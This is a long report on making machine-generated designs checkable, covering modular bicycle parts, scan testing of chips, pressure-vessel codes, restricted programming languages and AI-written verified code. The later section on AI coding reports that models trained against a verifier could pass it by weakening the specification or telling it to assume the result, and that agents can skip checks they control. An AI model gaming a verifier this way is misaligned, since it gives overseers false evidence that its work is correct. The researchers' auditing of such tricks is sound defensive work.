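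Reuse also offsets some of the drawbacks of modularity. In one of Ulrich's examples, a trailer maker can assemble 108 different trailers from 12 components. A component that many products use is usually cheaper, and often better for its price, because its supplier has had longer to refine it. It also builds up a record of use, so modular designs tend to become conventional ones. A reviewer who has already approved a module may need to check only its interfaces the next time, as long as it interacts with the new components around it only through those interfaces.

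These benefits matter less when a generator does the designing than when engineers do. A program that can redesign a whole bracket in an hour has little need to work on it in pieces or reuse old parts. The people who review its designs still benefit, because they can divide the work among specialists and rely on earlier approvals. But a company that accepts the extra weight and gets little of the benefit has a reason to prefer integral designs.

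### How Shimano displaced a modular industry

In the early 1980s, a bicycle maker could buy shifters, derailleurs (which move the chain between gears), freewheels, chains, hubs and brake levers from different companies, and they would work together. Fixson and Park report that more than 50 firms supplied these parts, and over half made three kinds or fewer. In 1984, only 5.6% of new road bicycle models used a single supplier for all six parts.

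Riders had to find each gear by feel, adjusting a lever until the chain ran properly. In 1985 the Japanese company Shimano introduced a shifter that clicked into a preset position for each gear. To make the clicks line up with the gears, Shimano redesigned the shifter, derailleur, freewheel and chain as a set, and the new parts did not work with those of other firms. Shimano put the system on its most expensive road bicycle parts first and on cheaper ones over the next two years. Its rivals SunTour, Campagnolo and Sachs/Huret had released their own incompatible systems by the end of 1987. In 1989 Shimano added the hub to the set, with a freewheel that let riders change gear while pedalling hard.

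By 1990, more than 90% of new road and mountain bicycle models had all six parts from a single firm. Shimano supplied 57% of the road models and almost 80% of the mountain models. Six years earlier, its share of road models had been between 12% and 20%, depending on the part. These figures count bicycle models, not sales, but the change is far too large for that to explain it. Fixson and Park also compared the main firms' magazine advertising and prices and found no differences that could account for Shimano's lead.

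The other large firms had to build integrated systems of their own to match the better shifting, which took them several years. But a small firm that made only chains lost its customers once the leading derailleurs no longer worked with its chains, however good the chains were. The number of firms that disappeared is therefore a poor measure of how much better the integrated design was.

Shimano's success wasn't inevitable. In the early 1980s it had tried to sell incompatible parts with better aerodynamics, but most riders saw no benefit, and dealers resented having to buy special tools. Shimano went back to interchangeable parts. When it introduced the clicking shifters, it gave dealers the tools for free and sent technicians to train them. It also helped that mountain biking was becoming popular, since riders on rough ground especially valued easy shifting.

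A market left to itself can therefore abandon a long-established modular design within a few years if customers notice that an integral one is better. But Fixson and Park chose this case because it was unusual, and they cite computers, web browsers and textbooks as products that became more modular over time. Whitney expects technical pressures to favour integral designs and business pressures to favour modular ones. If a generator found an integral design with an advantage as obvious as Shimano's, a voluntary rule favouring modules would probably not last long.

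Although bicycle makers gave up interchangeable parts, Shimano's parts did not become much harder to inspect. By Fixson and Park's measures, the largest change was that parts from different firms no longer fitted together. The physical connections changed only slightly and were as easy to undo as before, so a mechanic with the right tools could still take the set apart and see how it worked.

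## Circuits built to be tested

For nearly fifty years, chip makers have added structures to their circuits so that a tester can set and read the internal state. Engineers call this design for testability. Chip makers have kept to this restriction even though it makes their chips larger and slower, whereas bicycle makers gave up interchangeable parts within a few years of seeing something better. Most chip makers add these structures without any law requiring it.

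### Why a finished chip is hard to test

A factory that makes millions of copies of a chip will make some defective ones. A speck of dust can break a wire or join two wires that should be separate. The maker wants to find the defective chips before shipping them, but a tester can connect only to the pins, which leaves nearly all of the circuit out of direct reach.

Most of the difficulty comes from flip-flops, one-bit memories that hold a circuit's state between pulses of its clock. A circuit with n flip-flops has up to 2^n internal states. With m input pins, a complete test covers up to 2^(m+n) combinations. *LSI/VLSI Design for Testability Analysis and General Approach* (Lam, 1982) gives the example of a chip with 40 inputs and 140 storage elements. It would need 2^180 tests, which would take more than 10^39 years at ten million tests a second.

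Engineers therefore test for a list of likely faults. The usual list consists of stuck-at faults, in which a wire stays at 0 or at 1 whatever the rest of the circuit does. To find a wire stuck at 0, the tester has to apply inputs that would set the wire to 1 in a working circuit, and make the difference show up at an output pin. Controllability is how easily a tester can set a point inside the circuit to a chosen value. Observability is how easily a tester can detect that point's value from outside. Fault coverage is the percentage of the listed faults that a set of tests detects.

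Both can be very poor deep inside a chip. If a wire matters only after a counter reaches a million, the tester may have to run the clock for a million cycles before the test can begin. Even a high fault coverage includes only the faults on the list. Lam warned in 1982 that the stuck-at list was becoming inadequate for large chips, where neighbouring wires can also disturb each other.

### How a scan chain works

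In scan design, the engineer puts a switch in front of each flip-flop. In normal mode, the switch passes on the signal from the circuit's logic. In test mode, it passes on the output of the previous flip-flop instead, so the flip-flops form a long line called a scan chain, with both ends at pins. A test has four steps:

1. The tester puts the chip into test mode.
2. The tester feeds a pattern into the chain one bit at a time. Each clock pulse moves the earlier bits one place along, until every flip-flop holds its intended value.
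3. The tester sets the ordinary input pins and returns the chip to normal mode for one clock pulse. The flip-flops store whatever the logic has computed from the pattern.
4. The tester goes back to test mode, shifts the result out and compares it with the result a correct chip would give. The next pattern moves in behind it.

Suppose a chain has three flip-flops, and in normal mode a gate sets the third to 1 only if the first two both hold a 1. The tester loads the flip-flops with 1, 1 and 0, then gives one pulse in normal mode. The third flip-flop should now hold a 1. If it still holds a 0, the gate's output may be stuck.

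The tester no longer has to steer the circuit from state to state. Only combinational logic, whose outputs depend only on its present inputs, remains to be tested (Abraham, 2020, *Design for Testability*). Agrawal and Bushnell (2001), in *Design for Testability (DFT)*, report results for a benchmark circuit with 179 flip-flops. Each flip-flop became an extra input and an extra output for the test-writing program, which could then set 214 points instead of 35 and read 228 instead of 49. Fault coverage rose from 70.0% to 99.1%, and the program took 5 seconds instead of 5,533.

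Scan works only if all of the circuit's state is held in clocked flip-flops, the tester can control every clock from the pins, and no clock signal is also used as data. These rules would exclude Thompson's evolved circuit, which had loops and no clock.

Before scan, engineers relied on guidelines learned from experience, such as avoiding unclocked loops, and on experts who reviewed each design. Agrawal and Bushnell point out that experts weren't always available and people often had to write the tests by hand, with no guarantee of high coverage. With scan, one program checks the rules and another inserts the extra hardware. Neither program needs to be changed to process a circuit from an AI system.

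IBM's version is level-sensitive scan design. *A Logic Design Structure for LSI Testability* (1977) set out its two principles. The first is that a circuit's correct operation must not depend on how quickly signals rise and fall. The second, in Lam's summary, is that testers can set and read every internal storage element from outside. IBM's flip-flops use separate clocks for normal operation and for shifting.

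Built-in self-test and boundary scan extend the idea. In built-in self-test, the chip generates its own test patterns and checks the responses, so it can also test itself after it leaves the factory. The patterns are usually close to random, and random patterns are unlikely to reveal some faults (Paria, Ferdous and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Test Efficiency through Automated ATPG-Aware Lightweight Scan Instrumentation*). Boundary scan puts a chain of cells next to a chip's pins so that engineers can test the connections between chips on a circuit board. It has been an industry standard since 1990.

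### What scan costs

Suppose a circuit takes up 1,000,000 gate equivalents, where one gate equivalent is the area of a simple logic gate. If scan adds 2.5 gate equivalents to each of its 40,000 flip-flops, it adds 100,000 in total, and the circuit grows by 10%. If the circuit had only 10,000 flip-flops, it would grow by 2.5%. Designers can save some of this area by also using the test hardware for the circuit's ordinary work.

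Published figures have stayed in much the same range for over forty years.

| Source | Circuit | Added circuitry | Clock speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam (1982) | Usual range | 4–20% of gates | – |
| Lam (1982) | Processor part from a B-52 bomber's computer | 2.7% of gates | Not significant |
| Agrawal and Bushnell (2001) | Benchmark with 179 flip-flops | 15.7% of gates | – |
| Agrawal and Bushnell (2001) | Chip of 2,000 gates | 11.9–16.9% of area | 9–13% |
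| Paria and colleagues (2025) | Ten benchmarks | About 8% of area | – |

The last figure is an estimate from the data of Paria and colleagues. In the manufacturing process they used, a scan flip-flop takes up 26.28 square micrometres and a plain one 20.02, so the scan version is 31% larger. The larger flip-flops add about 8% to the total area of their ten circuits, and from 6% to 19% to individual circuits. Extra wiring would add a little more. The circuits come from benchmark collections of the 1980s and 1990s, so the increase could differ in a current product.

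Agrawal and Bushnell give a general guide for the overhead of a scan chain: about 10% of area and 5% of speed. The overhead was higher on their 2,000-gate chip, probably because flip-flops filled nearly half of its cell area. Its area overhead fell from 16.9% to 11.9% when the designers arranged the chain to suit the layout.

Most of the speed loss comes from the switch that every signal must pass through to enter a flip-flop. Designers can recover some of that speed by using more area. Chinnery's *High Performance and Low Power Design Techniques for ASIC and Custom* compares flip-flops for 28-nanometre chips. A fast ordinary scan flip-flop took 21.7% of the clock period, while a level-sensitive one with no switch in the signal's path took 15.9% but was about two-thirds larger.

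Scan also takes time on the tester. With p patterns and a chain of n flip-flops, a test needs

(p + 1)n + p

clock pulses, because the tester has to fill the whole chain for each pattern and empty it once more at the end. A chip with 2,000 flip-flops and 500 patterns needs about a million pulses. If the designer splits the flip-flops into 20 chains of 100 and the tester fills them all at once, it needs only about 50,600. The largest circuit in the work by Paria and colleagues had 6,062 flip-flops in its chain and needed 71 million pulses. Chip makers now also compress the patterns and expand them on the chip.

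Shifting also uses a lot of power. In the same ten circuits, an average of 48% of the flip-flops changed value at each pulse while a pattern moved through the chain, compared with 20% at the single pulse in normal mode. If the chip gets too hot, the tester has to shift more slowly.

Adding test hardware beyond ordinary scan can make circuits much larger and slower. Paria and colleagues added hardware that made hard-to-reach points easier to set and read, which reduced the number of test patterns by an average of 32%. But that version also made the circuits an average of 53% larger and more than doubled their delay. Ordinary scan had already detected every fault on the list, so few makers would add this hardware just to shorten the test.

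### The larger cost of regular building blocks

Scan accounts for only a small part of the performance that digital designers have given up. Most of them build chips from ready-made standard cells, which software selects, places and connects. In a fully custom chip, engineers draw the individual transistors and wires.

Early comparisons strongly favoured custom design. *Achieving 550 MHz in an ASIC Methodology* (Chinnery, Nikolić and Keutzer, 2001) reported that good automated designs were typically two to five times slower than hand-crafted ones. *Overview of the Factors Affecting the Power Consumption* (Chinnery and Keutzer) found that automated designs used three to seven times as much power as custom ones. Chinnery and Keutzer believed that better methods could reduce this to 2.6 times. Their examples had features of 0.6 to 0.13 micrometres, sizes current from the mid-1990s to the early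 2000s.

These figures are out of date. According to Chinnery, the gap in speed had fallen below a factor of two by 2013. Toshiba even used automated design with standard cells to rebuild a processor core from the Cell chip, which ran the PlayStation 3. The new core was 12.5% faster and 30% smaller than a custom version with transistors of the same generation.

Much of that improvement came from making the core square instead of tall, which shortened its wires by 30%. A custom team could have done this too, but redrawing a core by hand takes a very long time. Chinnery estimates that automated design is roughly 16 times as productive as fully custom design. The best possible custom core can't be worse than the best one made from standard cells, since custom designers can use the same cells. But a team with a deadline can only choose among the designs it finds in time, and the restriction seems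 to have helped Toshiba search faster.

Chinnery also estimated where the gap came from. The processor's general organisation could make a typical automated design 2.1 times slower than a custom one, but it did not slow an excellent automated design. The style of logic made even excellent automated designs 1.2 times slower, and the design and sizing of cells and wires made them 1.1 times slower. These last two factors come closest to measuring the effect of restricting designs to standard cells, so most of the old gap seems to have come from the extra work put into custom chips. Chinnery found that by 2013 most custom chips also used automated methods, except for their memories and the parts where speed mattered most.

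Programmable chips, such as the one Thompson used, are far more restrictive, because their cells and wires are already in place. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) compared the same circuits on a programmable chip and in standard cells, both made with 90-nanometre technology. Circuits made only of ordinary logic needed on average 35 times as much area on the programmable chip, with a range of 17 to 54. The programmable versions were also three to four times slower and used about 14 times as much power for switching.

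The connections explain most of the difference in area. In a similar programmable chip that Kuon and Rose had modelled, the parts that did the logic and held the state took up only 3.4% of a typical block. Most of the rest made the connections configurable. Programmable chips also contain some fixed blocks, such as memories and multipliers, and circuits that used both needed only 18 times the area. Kuon and Rose estimated that a design using all of a chip's fixed blocks could need less than five times the area. Manufacturers have added many more fixed blocks since 2007, so the figure of 35 is probably too high for many current chips.

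### Why companies pay

Customers accept these losses because a new chip is so expensive to develop. According to *Design Conductor* (2026), a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months to develop, even with hundreds of engineers. For a company that needs 10,000 chips, that is more than $40,000 per chip before manufacturing. A programmable chip is much cheaper for such a company, even if most of the chip's area is wasted. Customers would have less reason to accept the losses if AI agents made chip design cheap, although they would still have to pay for the factory's set-up.

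Scan reduces the cost of testing and the number of faulty chips that reach customers. NASA's guide to chips for spacecraft warns that complex chips without test features can be prohibitively expensive to test to a high standard of reliability. Lam reports that Motorola cut the testing time for its 68000 processor from several minutes per chip to several seconds by using an extra 2% of chip area and testing the chip in separate parts.

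A rough calculation shows how faulty chips affect the decision. Let Y be the share of chips that leave the factory without a fault, and T the fault coverage. If all faults are equally likely and independent, a share Y^T of the chips passes the test, and the share of those that is nevertheless faulty is

1 − Y^(1−T)

Suppose that Y is 80% and that a good chip costs $10 to make. With the 70.0% coverage that Agrawal and Bushnell's benchmark had without scan, 6.5% of the shipped chips would be faulty. With 99.1% coverage, 0.2% would be.

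If scan makes the chip 10% larger, fewer chips fit on each disc of silicon, and each chip is more likely to contain a defect. This raises the cost of a good chip by $1.25, to about $11.25. In return, the company ships about 6.3 fewer faulty chips per hundred, so scan pays for itself if each faulty chip that reaches a customer costs the company more than about $20. Replacing a circuit board in a server or a car can easily cost more than that.

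The prices are invented, and the formula probably exaggerates the benefit. Real defects tend to cluster on the same chips, so fewer faulty chips slip through than the formula predicts. A company without scan could also write more tests and get above 70% coverage. But the benchmark's test-writing program had already run about a thousand times longer without scan, so higher coverage would have taken a lot more work.

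Companies adopted some kinds of testability less readily. Lam also examined self-checking circuits, which duplicate critical parts and compare the results while the chip is running. Unlike a factory test, they can catch a failure that happens years after manufacture, but Lam estimated that they would add at least 250% to the number of gates. By 2001, scan was the most popular technique, according to Agrawal and Bushnell. Lam cites studies in which built-in testing reduced the lifetime cost of systems by up to 70%. This seems too high for weapons, because most of the saving would come from operation and support, which Lam puts at no more than about half of a typical weapon's lifetime cost.

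Scan has an advantage over many safety rules because the company that gives up chip area for it is also the one that would have to replace the faulty chips.

### Correct copies of a dangerous design

A scan test compares each chip's responses with those a program has calculated from the design, so every accurate copy of a dangerous design passes. Suppose a brake controller contains a counter that overflows after 400 days and releases the brakes. A scan test with 100% fault coverage would confirm that the counter and the release circuit work as designed.

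Scan can help a reviewer who already suspects the counter. Instead of waiting 400 days for it to overflow, the reviewer could load it with a value just below the overflow, return the chip to normal mode and watch what happens. Lam describes a similar method for finding faults, in which engineers restore the state from just before an error and step the machine forward one clock pulse at a time. But the circuit can be fully testable and still not be inspectable, because a reviewer with no particular suspicion would see 40,000 ones and zeros with no explanation of what they mean.

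This access can also create a security risk, because an attacker who can shift out a chip's internal state may be able to read its secret keys. Paria and colleagues list several ways to lock or disguise the scan chain to prevent this, but each makes the chip a little harder for an outsider to examine.

### AI chip designers and the test rules

Kuon and Rose added scan chains by turning on an option in their design software, which replaced every flip-flop with a scan version. An AI agent that designs chips with the same software can turn on that option instead of inventing scan chains.

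The rules about clocks and resets are harder, because the software can't reliably repair a circuit that breaks them. *VeriRAG* (Qi, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could make the repairs in the code that describes a circuit. It used 317 test files, each with one of four kinds of violation, such as a clock that the circuit generates internally or a reset that the tester can't control from the pins. A repair counted only if design software could still turn the code into a circuit, found no remaining violations and confirmed that the new circuit was logically equivalent to the old one.

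OpenAI's o1 repaired 7% of the files from a simple prompt. It repaired 54% when the system also gave it a corrected example of a similar circuit and let it try again after reading the error reports. o1 dates from 2024, and current models would very likely do better. Qi and colleagues say that most work on language models for chip design has focused on whether circuits function correctly and largely neglected testability.

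These rules suit AI generators because a program can check whether a design follows them, so nobody has to trust the generator's own description. The equivalence check has the same limit as scan, though. It ensures that a repair preserves what the circuit does, including anything dangerous.

Newer systems do far more of the design work. *Design Conductor* describes an AI agent that designed a processor able to run Linux, through to a layout ready for manufacturing. Its successor, described in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), took 80 hours to design a chip for running AI models. The first paper mainly emphasizes functional testing, which looks for mistakes in the design before manufacturing. Such testing is more relevant to safety than scan is, but it can only find behaviour that differs from what somebody specified.

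*REFORGE* (2026) has language models produce several different repairs for the same bug in a circuit's code. It separately measures how many repairs pass, how strong the evidence from each check is, and whether the repairs still differ once software has turned them into circuits. A designer can then choose the cleanest of the verified repairs, or the one that gives the smallest or fastest circuit. A company that wanted inspectable chips could tell its designers to choose the cleanest, and the performance figures for the other repairs would show how much larger or slower that choice made the circuit.

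## Engineering codes and restricted programming languages

A program can check whether a circuit follows the scan rules without knowing what the circuit is for. Engineering codes similarly help the people who approve machines and buildings. A committee works out in advance what makes a design safe and turns its conclusions into rules. The designer follows the rules, and the checker confirms that the design complies, often without having to know why each rule works.

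A code like this is prescriptive, because it fixes materials, dimensions and methods of calculation. A performance-based code sets a required result, and the designer must show that the design achieves it.

### The wall of a pressure vessel

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a widely used code for boilers and pressure vessels. Section VIII covers pressure vessels, and its Division 1 is simpler to apply than its Division 2. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) explains how the two divisions differ.

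Division 1 relies on design by rule. The designer works out the loads, picks an equation and looks up the allowable stress for the material, without a detailed stress analysis. In a plain cylinder, the largest stress runs around the circumference, like the tension in a barrel hoop. With internal pressure p, radius R and wall thickness t, this stress is about pR/t. If S is the allowable stress, the thinnest permitted wall is therefore about

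t = pR/S

S includes the safety margin. Unless the metal is hot enough to stretch slowly under a steady load, S is the smaller of two-thirds of the yield strength (the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently) and the tensile strength (the stress at which it breaks) divided by a margin.

The example vessel has a radius of 1 metre and an internal pressure of 2.8 megapascals (MPa), about 28 times atmospheric pressure. Its steel yields at 350 MPa and breaks at 490 MPa, close to the strengths of a plate that the vessel maker TFES recommends for saving money. The table uses the margins in the 2021 edition.

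| Rules | Margin on tensile strength | Allowable stress | Wall thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1 | 3.5 | 140 MPa | 20.0 mm |
| Division 2, Class 1 | 3.0 | 163 MPa | 17.1 mm |
| Division 2, Class 2 | 2.4 | 204 MPa | 13.7 mm |

Small corrections in the code's own equations change these figures by about 1%. The Class 2 wall is 31% thinner than the Division 1 wall, so the simpler rules require about 46% more steel. The gap depends on the steel. For a steel that yielded at 260 MPa, the two-thirds limit would cap S at 173 MPa, and the Class 2 wall would be 16.2 mm thick, only 19% thinner than the Division 1 wall.

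### What the thinner wall requires

Under Division 2, the buyer must supply a specification that covers the loads, the operating conditions and how long the vessel must resist fatigue (cracking under repeated loads). For Class 2, a certifying engineer must sign the specification. The designer calculates the stresses in detail, including those from heat, and applies different limits to different kinds of stress. Division 2 also has rules for common shapes. Where no rule fits, the designer must analyse the part for collapse, local failure, buckling and repeated loading.

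Anyone who can do arithmetic can check the Division 1 wall. A Division 2 analysis is harder to check because the reviewer has to judge whether the analyst included the right loads and sorted the stresses correctly. Lower and colleagues warn that this sorting takes significant knowledge and judgement for complicated shapes.

Easier checking therefore requires roughly this much extra steel, though the comparison is inexact because the two divisions don't cover the same hazards. Division 1 has no rules for preventing fatigue failure, so a vessel that fills and empties a hundred times a day could meet the division's thickness rule and still crack, despite the thicker wall. A checker who only confirmed that the designer had followed the rule would miss this risk.

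EPCLand's guide for engineers, *ASME Sec VIII Div 1 vs Div 2*, presents the choice between the two divisions as a commercial one, in which Division 2 offers lighter vessels and faster welding but requires more engineering work. If AI systems greatly reduced the cost of the analysis, more buyers would probably choose Division 2, and reviewers would have to check more of its difficult documents.

### Designs that the rules don't cover

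A designer who follows a prescriptive rule can rely on the committee's argument for safety, but one who departs from it has to make the argument themselves. ASME publishes Code Cases, which are approved exceptions and alternatives to its standard requirements, so a new method can become available to everyone once ASME accepts it.

Even using a newer edition of a code can require proof of safety. Lower and colleagues wrote their comparison for the US Department of Transportation because pipeline regulations still referred to the 2007 edition of the ASME code. An operator who wants to depart from the regulations can apply for a special permit and document that the alternative is equally safe. The comparison, which operators could use as evidence, runs to more than 350 pages.

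Building codes often offer a performance-based alternative to prescriptive rules. A prescriptive fire rule might limit how far anyone has to walk to reach an exit. A designer who wants a longer route can try to show that people will still get out before the smoke reaches them. Suppose a simulation finds that people need five minutes to get out and that the smoke will take eight minutes to reach them. The approving official then has to judge whether the designer assumed a large enough fire and how quickly people would respond to the alarm, which is much harder than measuring the route. If people took four minutes longer to start moving than the simulation assumed, some would be caught in the smoke.

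The US Federal Aviation Administration writes special conditions when its existing rules don't adequately cover a novel feature of an aircraft. The manufacturer must then show that the design meets them. The large lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787 needed special conditions, which the agency proposed in April 2007 and issued that October. One condition was that the batteries be designed to prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature.

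In January 2013, batteries overheated on two 787s, and regulators grounded the fleet for about three months. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but these two overheated before the fleet had flown 100,000. The special conditions had identified the right hazard, but the evidence that the design avoided it was flawed. Because this type of aircraft battery was new, it had no long service record that could have exposed the mistake earlier.

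### Rules that make programs predictable

Programmers who write software for spacecraft, cars and aircraft often use only part of a programming language. *The Power of 10*, by Holzmann, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives ten rules for safety-critical programs in C. Three of them show how a restriction helps a checker.

The first bans recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Recursion could make a chain of calls any length, but without it every chain ends, and a checking tool can follow them all. Suppose the main program needs 200 bytes of working memory. It calls one function that needs 300 bytes and another that needs 100, and the second calls a third that needs 500. The most demanding chain needs 800 bytes, so the engineer knows that 1,000 will always be enough.

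Another rule requires a fixed upper limit on how many times each loop can run. If a loop runs at most 100 times, and a loop inside it runs at most 50 times with 20 instructions per pass, the inner loop executes at most 100,000 instructions. An engineer can use such limits to show that a flight controller will respond in time. No tool can do this for every possible program, for the same reason that no general method can predict every pattern in Rule 110.

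Holzmann also bans requests for new memory after the program has started. A program that keeps requesting memory may run out at a bad moment or wait an unpredictable time for it. With this rule and no recursion, a tool can calculate the most memory the program will ever use.

The drawback is that the program has to reserve enough memory for the worst case. If it usually handles 10 messages at a time but might receive 1,000, and each takes 2 kilobytes, it needs 2 megabytes from the start instead of 20 kilobytes. It doesn't necessarily run more slowly, because it no longer spends time looking for free memory.

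MISRA C, a set of rules common in the car industry, restricts C in a similar way. SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada, goes further. It limits the use of two names for the same piece of memory, so a proof tool can assume that changing one variable doesn't change the others. Programmers also write annotations that state what each part of the program requires and guarantees, and the tool tries to prove them.

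Proofs have traditionally taken a lot of labour to write. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. AI systems could reduce this labour, since they can write the proofs as well as the code.

### AI systems writing restricted code

*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked five chatbots to write code that followed MISRA's rules for C++. None of the code fully complied. A standard checking program found 13 violations in DeepSeek's code and 67 in Meta AI's. But each chatbot corrected a violation when the researchers pointed it out, so connecting the checking program to the chatbot would probably have removed many of the violations.

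Most coding agents decide for themselves when to run such a check. *Generation and Verification* (2026), a paper on automotive software, argues that developers should be able to start the check directly, because a check that an agent can skip isn't reliable. This precaution takes little effort, and it matters more as agents work for longer without supervision.

Other researchers have AI systems write in languages designed for proving programs correct. In Dafny, the programmer states what a function requires and guarantees, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets the guarantee for every permitted input. The verifier often needs hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. In the DafnyBench test, a model must restore the hints removed from 782 programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that the best model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024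 to 89%, and that 96% of the programs were solved by at least one model.

Writing both the code and its proof is harder, and success varies with the language. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, models succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus (a proof tool for the language Rust) and 26.8% in Lean. The models' familiarity with each language may explain some of this difference. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), seven open-weight models tried 11 problems in Dafny, given only a plain description of each. Five produced no verified programs, and the best, Gemma 4-31B, solved 54.55% of the problems. A rule requiring an unfamiliar language could therefore exclude weaker generators for reasons unrelated to the quality of their designs.

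Training can close much of the gap. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models with a score based on how much of a proof they completed. A model could get past the verifier by weakening the specification or telling the verifier to assume what it should prove, so the researchers audited each answer and scored both tricks below a partial proof that used neither. On programs from DafnyBench that the models had not trained on, success at writing the code and proof together rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% after training with a simple pass-or-fail score.

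Success rose from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof, which uses problems from real Python projects. But each proof concerns a separate Python program that models the behaviour the project needs. When the system also had to change the project itself, only 72.5% of its changes passed the project's tests, up from 59.6% before training. A proof about a model of the software is useful evidence, but here it could not replace testing the software.

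### What the verifier has proved

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. As in the Safeguarded AI plan, a checking program would reject any invalid proof, but people would still have to review the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models of the system become the bottleneck.

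Specifications can be long. In the work by Ma and colleagues, the median length was 16 lines for DafnyBench and 117 for SWE-Proof. A careful person can read 117 lines, but noticing that a requirement is missing is much harder.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined what the verifier had proved about AI-written programs. They reproduced an existing method in which a language model writes Dafny code that a program translates into Python. The last two columns show shares of the programs that the verifier accepted.

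| Set of coding problems | Accepted by the verifier | Stated any guarantee about the result | Tied a guarantee to a named specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

For most of these programs, the verifier had confirmed properties such as that the code would finish, but not that it gave the right answer. The last column is a strict test, since a programmer can write a good guarantee without referring to a separate specification. The column before it is stronger evidence of this gap, because a program with no guarantee about its result can't have a proof that the result is correct.

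A stated guarantee can also be too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification only requires the result to be zero or more. The function returns 0 for the list 5, 3 and 7, and the verifier still accepts the program. Vempaty and colleagues' own system ties every program to a specification, yet 11.48% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems and 14.82% failed on another. A reviewer should therefore ask for the specification and test results as well as the verifier's result.

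### Proof without a restricted language

One argument for restricted languages is that it is hard to prove anything about ordinary programs, but this is becoming easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries, without anyone first rewriting them in a special language.

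The proofs show that the programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the work took about 180 million lines of proof, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

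Proofs of this length would have taken far too much work to write by hand. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models produced verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook on programming and proof. The company estimates that people would have needed three person-months for the translation and two and a half person-years for the verification.

A company that only wants to rule out crashes now has less reason to restrict the language. But a library can give a wrong answer or leak a secret without crashing, and 600,000 lines of proof won't help a person understand what the library does. Readable code is still useful to a reviewer looking for dangers that nobody has specified.

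### Old practice and shared errors

Critics of prescriptive codes argue that such codes preserve old practice and spread any mistake to everyone who follows them. The boiler section of the ASME code provides some support for the first complaint. According to a note, its rules for reinforcing the metal around openings are based on vessels with safety factors of 4 and 5. The current safety factor is 3.5, so the rules rest on experience with thicker vessels than engineers now build.

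A cautious rule can even do harm. The traditional rule for openings in vessels requires designers to replace the metal that the hole removes. Lower and colleagues report that for some shapes this adds too much reinforcement, which can make the vessel crack from fatigue sooner. Division 2 has a more accurate method, but Division 1 still used the traditional rule in 2021.

The 1994 Northridge earthquake in California exposed a flaw in a standard welded joint between steel beams and columns. Building codes had accepted the joint, and engineers expected it to bend without breaking. Inspectors found fractured joints in more than 100 buildings, though none of the buildings collapsed. The code writers withdrew their general approval of the joint later that year. Using a standard design had spread the fault widely, but it also meant inspectors knew where to look for it in other buildings.

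Defenders of codes reply that committees learn from failures like this. The ASME code followed a 1905 boiler explosion that killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory. Committees can also revise codes before an accident happens. *2025 Update to Asme Section Viii, Division 2, Part 5* describes the largest revision of Division 2 since 2007, including new rules on damage from long exposure to heat. The insurer Munich Re reports that the 2025 nuclear rules use newer test data to remove unnecessary caution about the combined effects of heat and repeated loading.

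This reply works well in a field where designs change slowly and people investigate failures. It is weaker for AI generators, because recent editions of the ASME code have come out two years apart, and a generator can produce a great many designs in that time. A fault that takes ten years to appear could by then be in all of them. Closer links between codes add to the risk. According to CEI's *What’s New in ASME Section VIII 2025*, several Division 1 rules in the 2025 edition refer to Division 2 for their calculations. Engineers have fewer conflicting methods to learn, but an error in a shared method would now affect vessels built under either division.

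## Drug-likeness rules for generated molecules

Chemists who design pills also have prescriptive rules, although no regulator enforces them. The best known is the rule of five, which Christopher Lipinski and colleagues at Pfizer published in 1997. Researchers now build this rule and several later scores into molecule generators to keep the generated molecules similar to drugs that already work.

### The rule of five

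A pill works only if its active molecule dissolves in the gut and crosses the gut wall into the blood. Under the rule of five, poor absorption is more likely if a molecule breaks two or more of these limits:

- a molecular weight of at most 500 daltons (a hydrogen atom weighs about one)
- a calculated logP of at most 5, where logP measures greasiness (at 5, the molecule is 100,000 times as concentrated in an oily liquid as in the water beside it)
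- at most 5 hydrogen-bond donors, which are mostly N–H and O–H groups
- at most 10 hydrogen-bond acceptors, which are mostly nitrogen and oxygen atoms

Water binds to a molecule's hydrogen-bond donors and acceptors, and the molecule has to shed that water to enter the fatty membrane of a cell. Larger molecules tend to have more of these groups and to be more flexible, which makes crossing the membrane harder. Very greasy molecules dissolve poorly in water.

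BioCentury's *Deconstructing the rule of five* (2018) reports that the data behind the rule of five came from 2,245 compounds that had entered Phase II, when researchers first test whether a drug works in patients. Lipinski set each limit near the 90th percentile, so about one in ten of those compounds exceeded any given limit.

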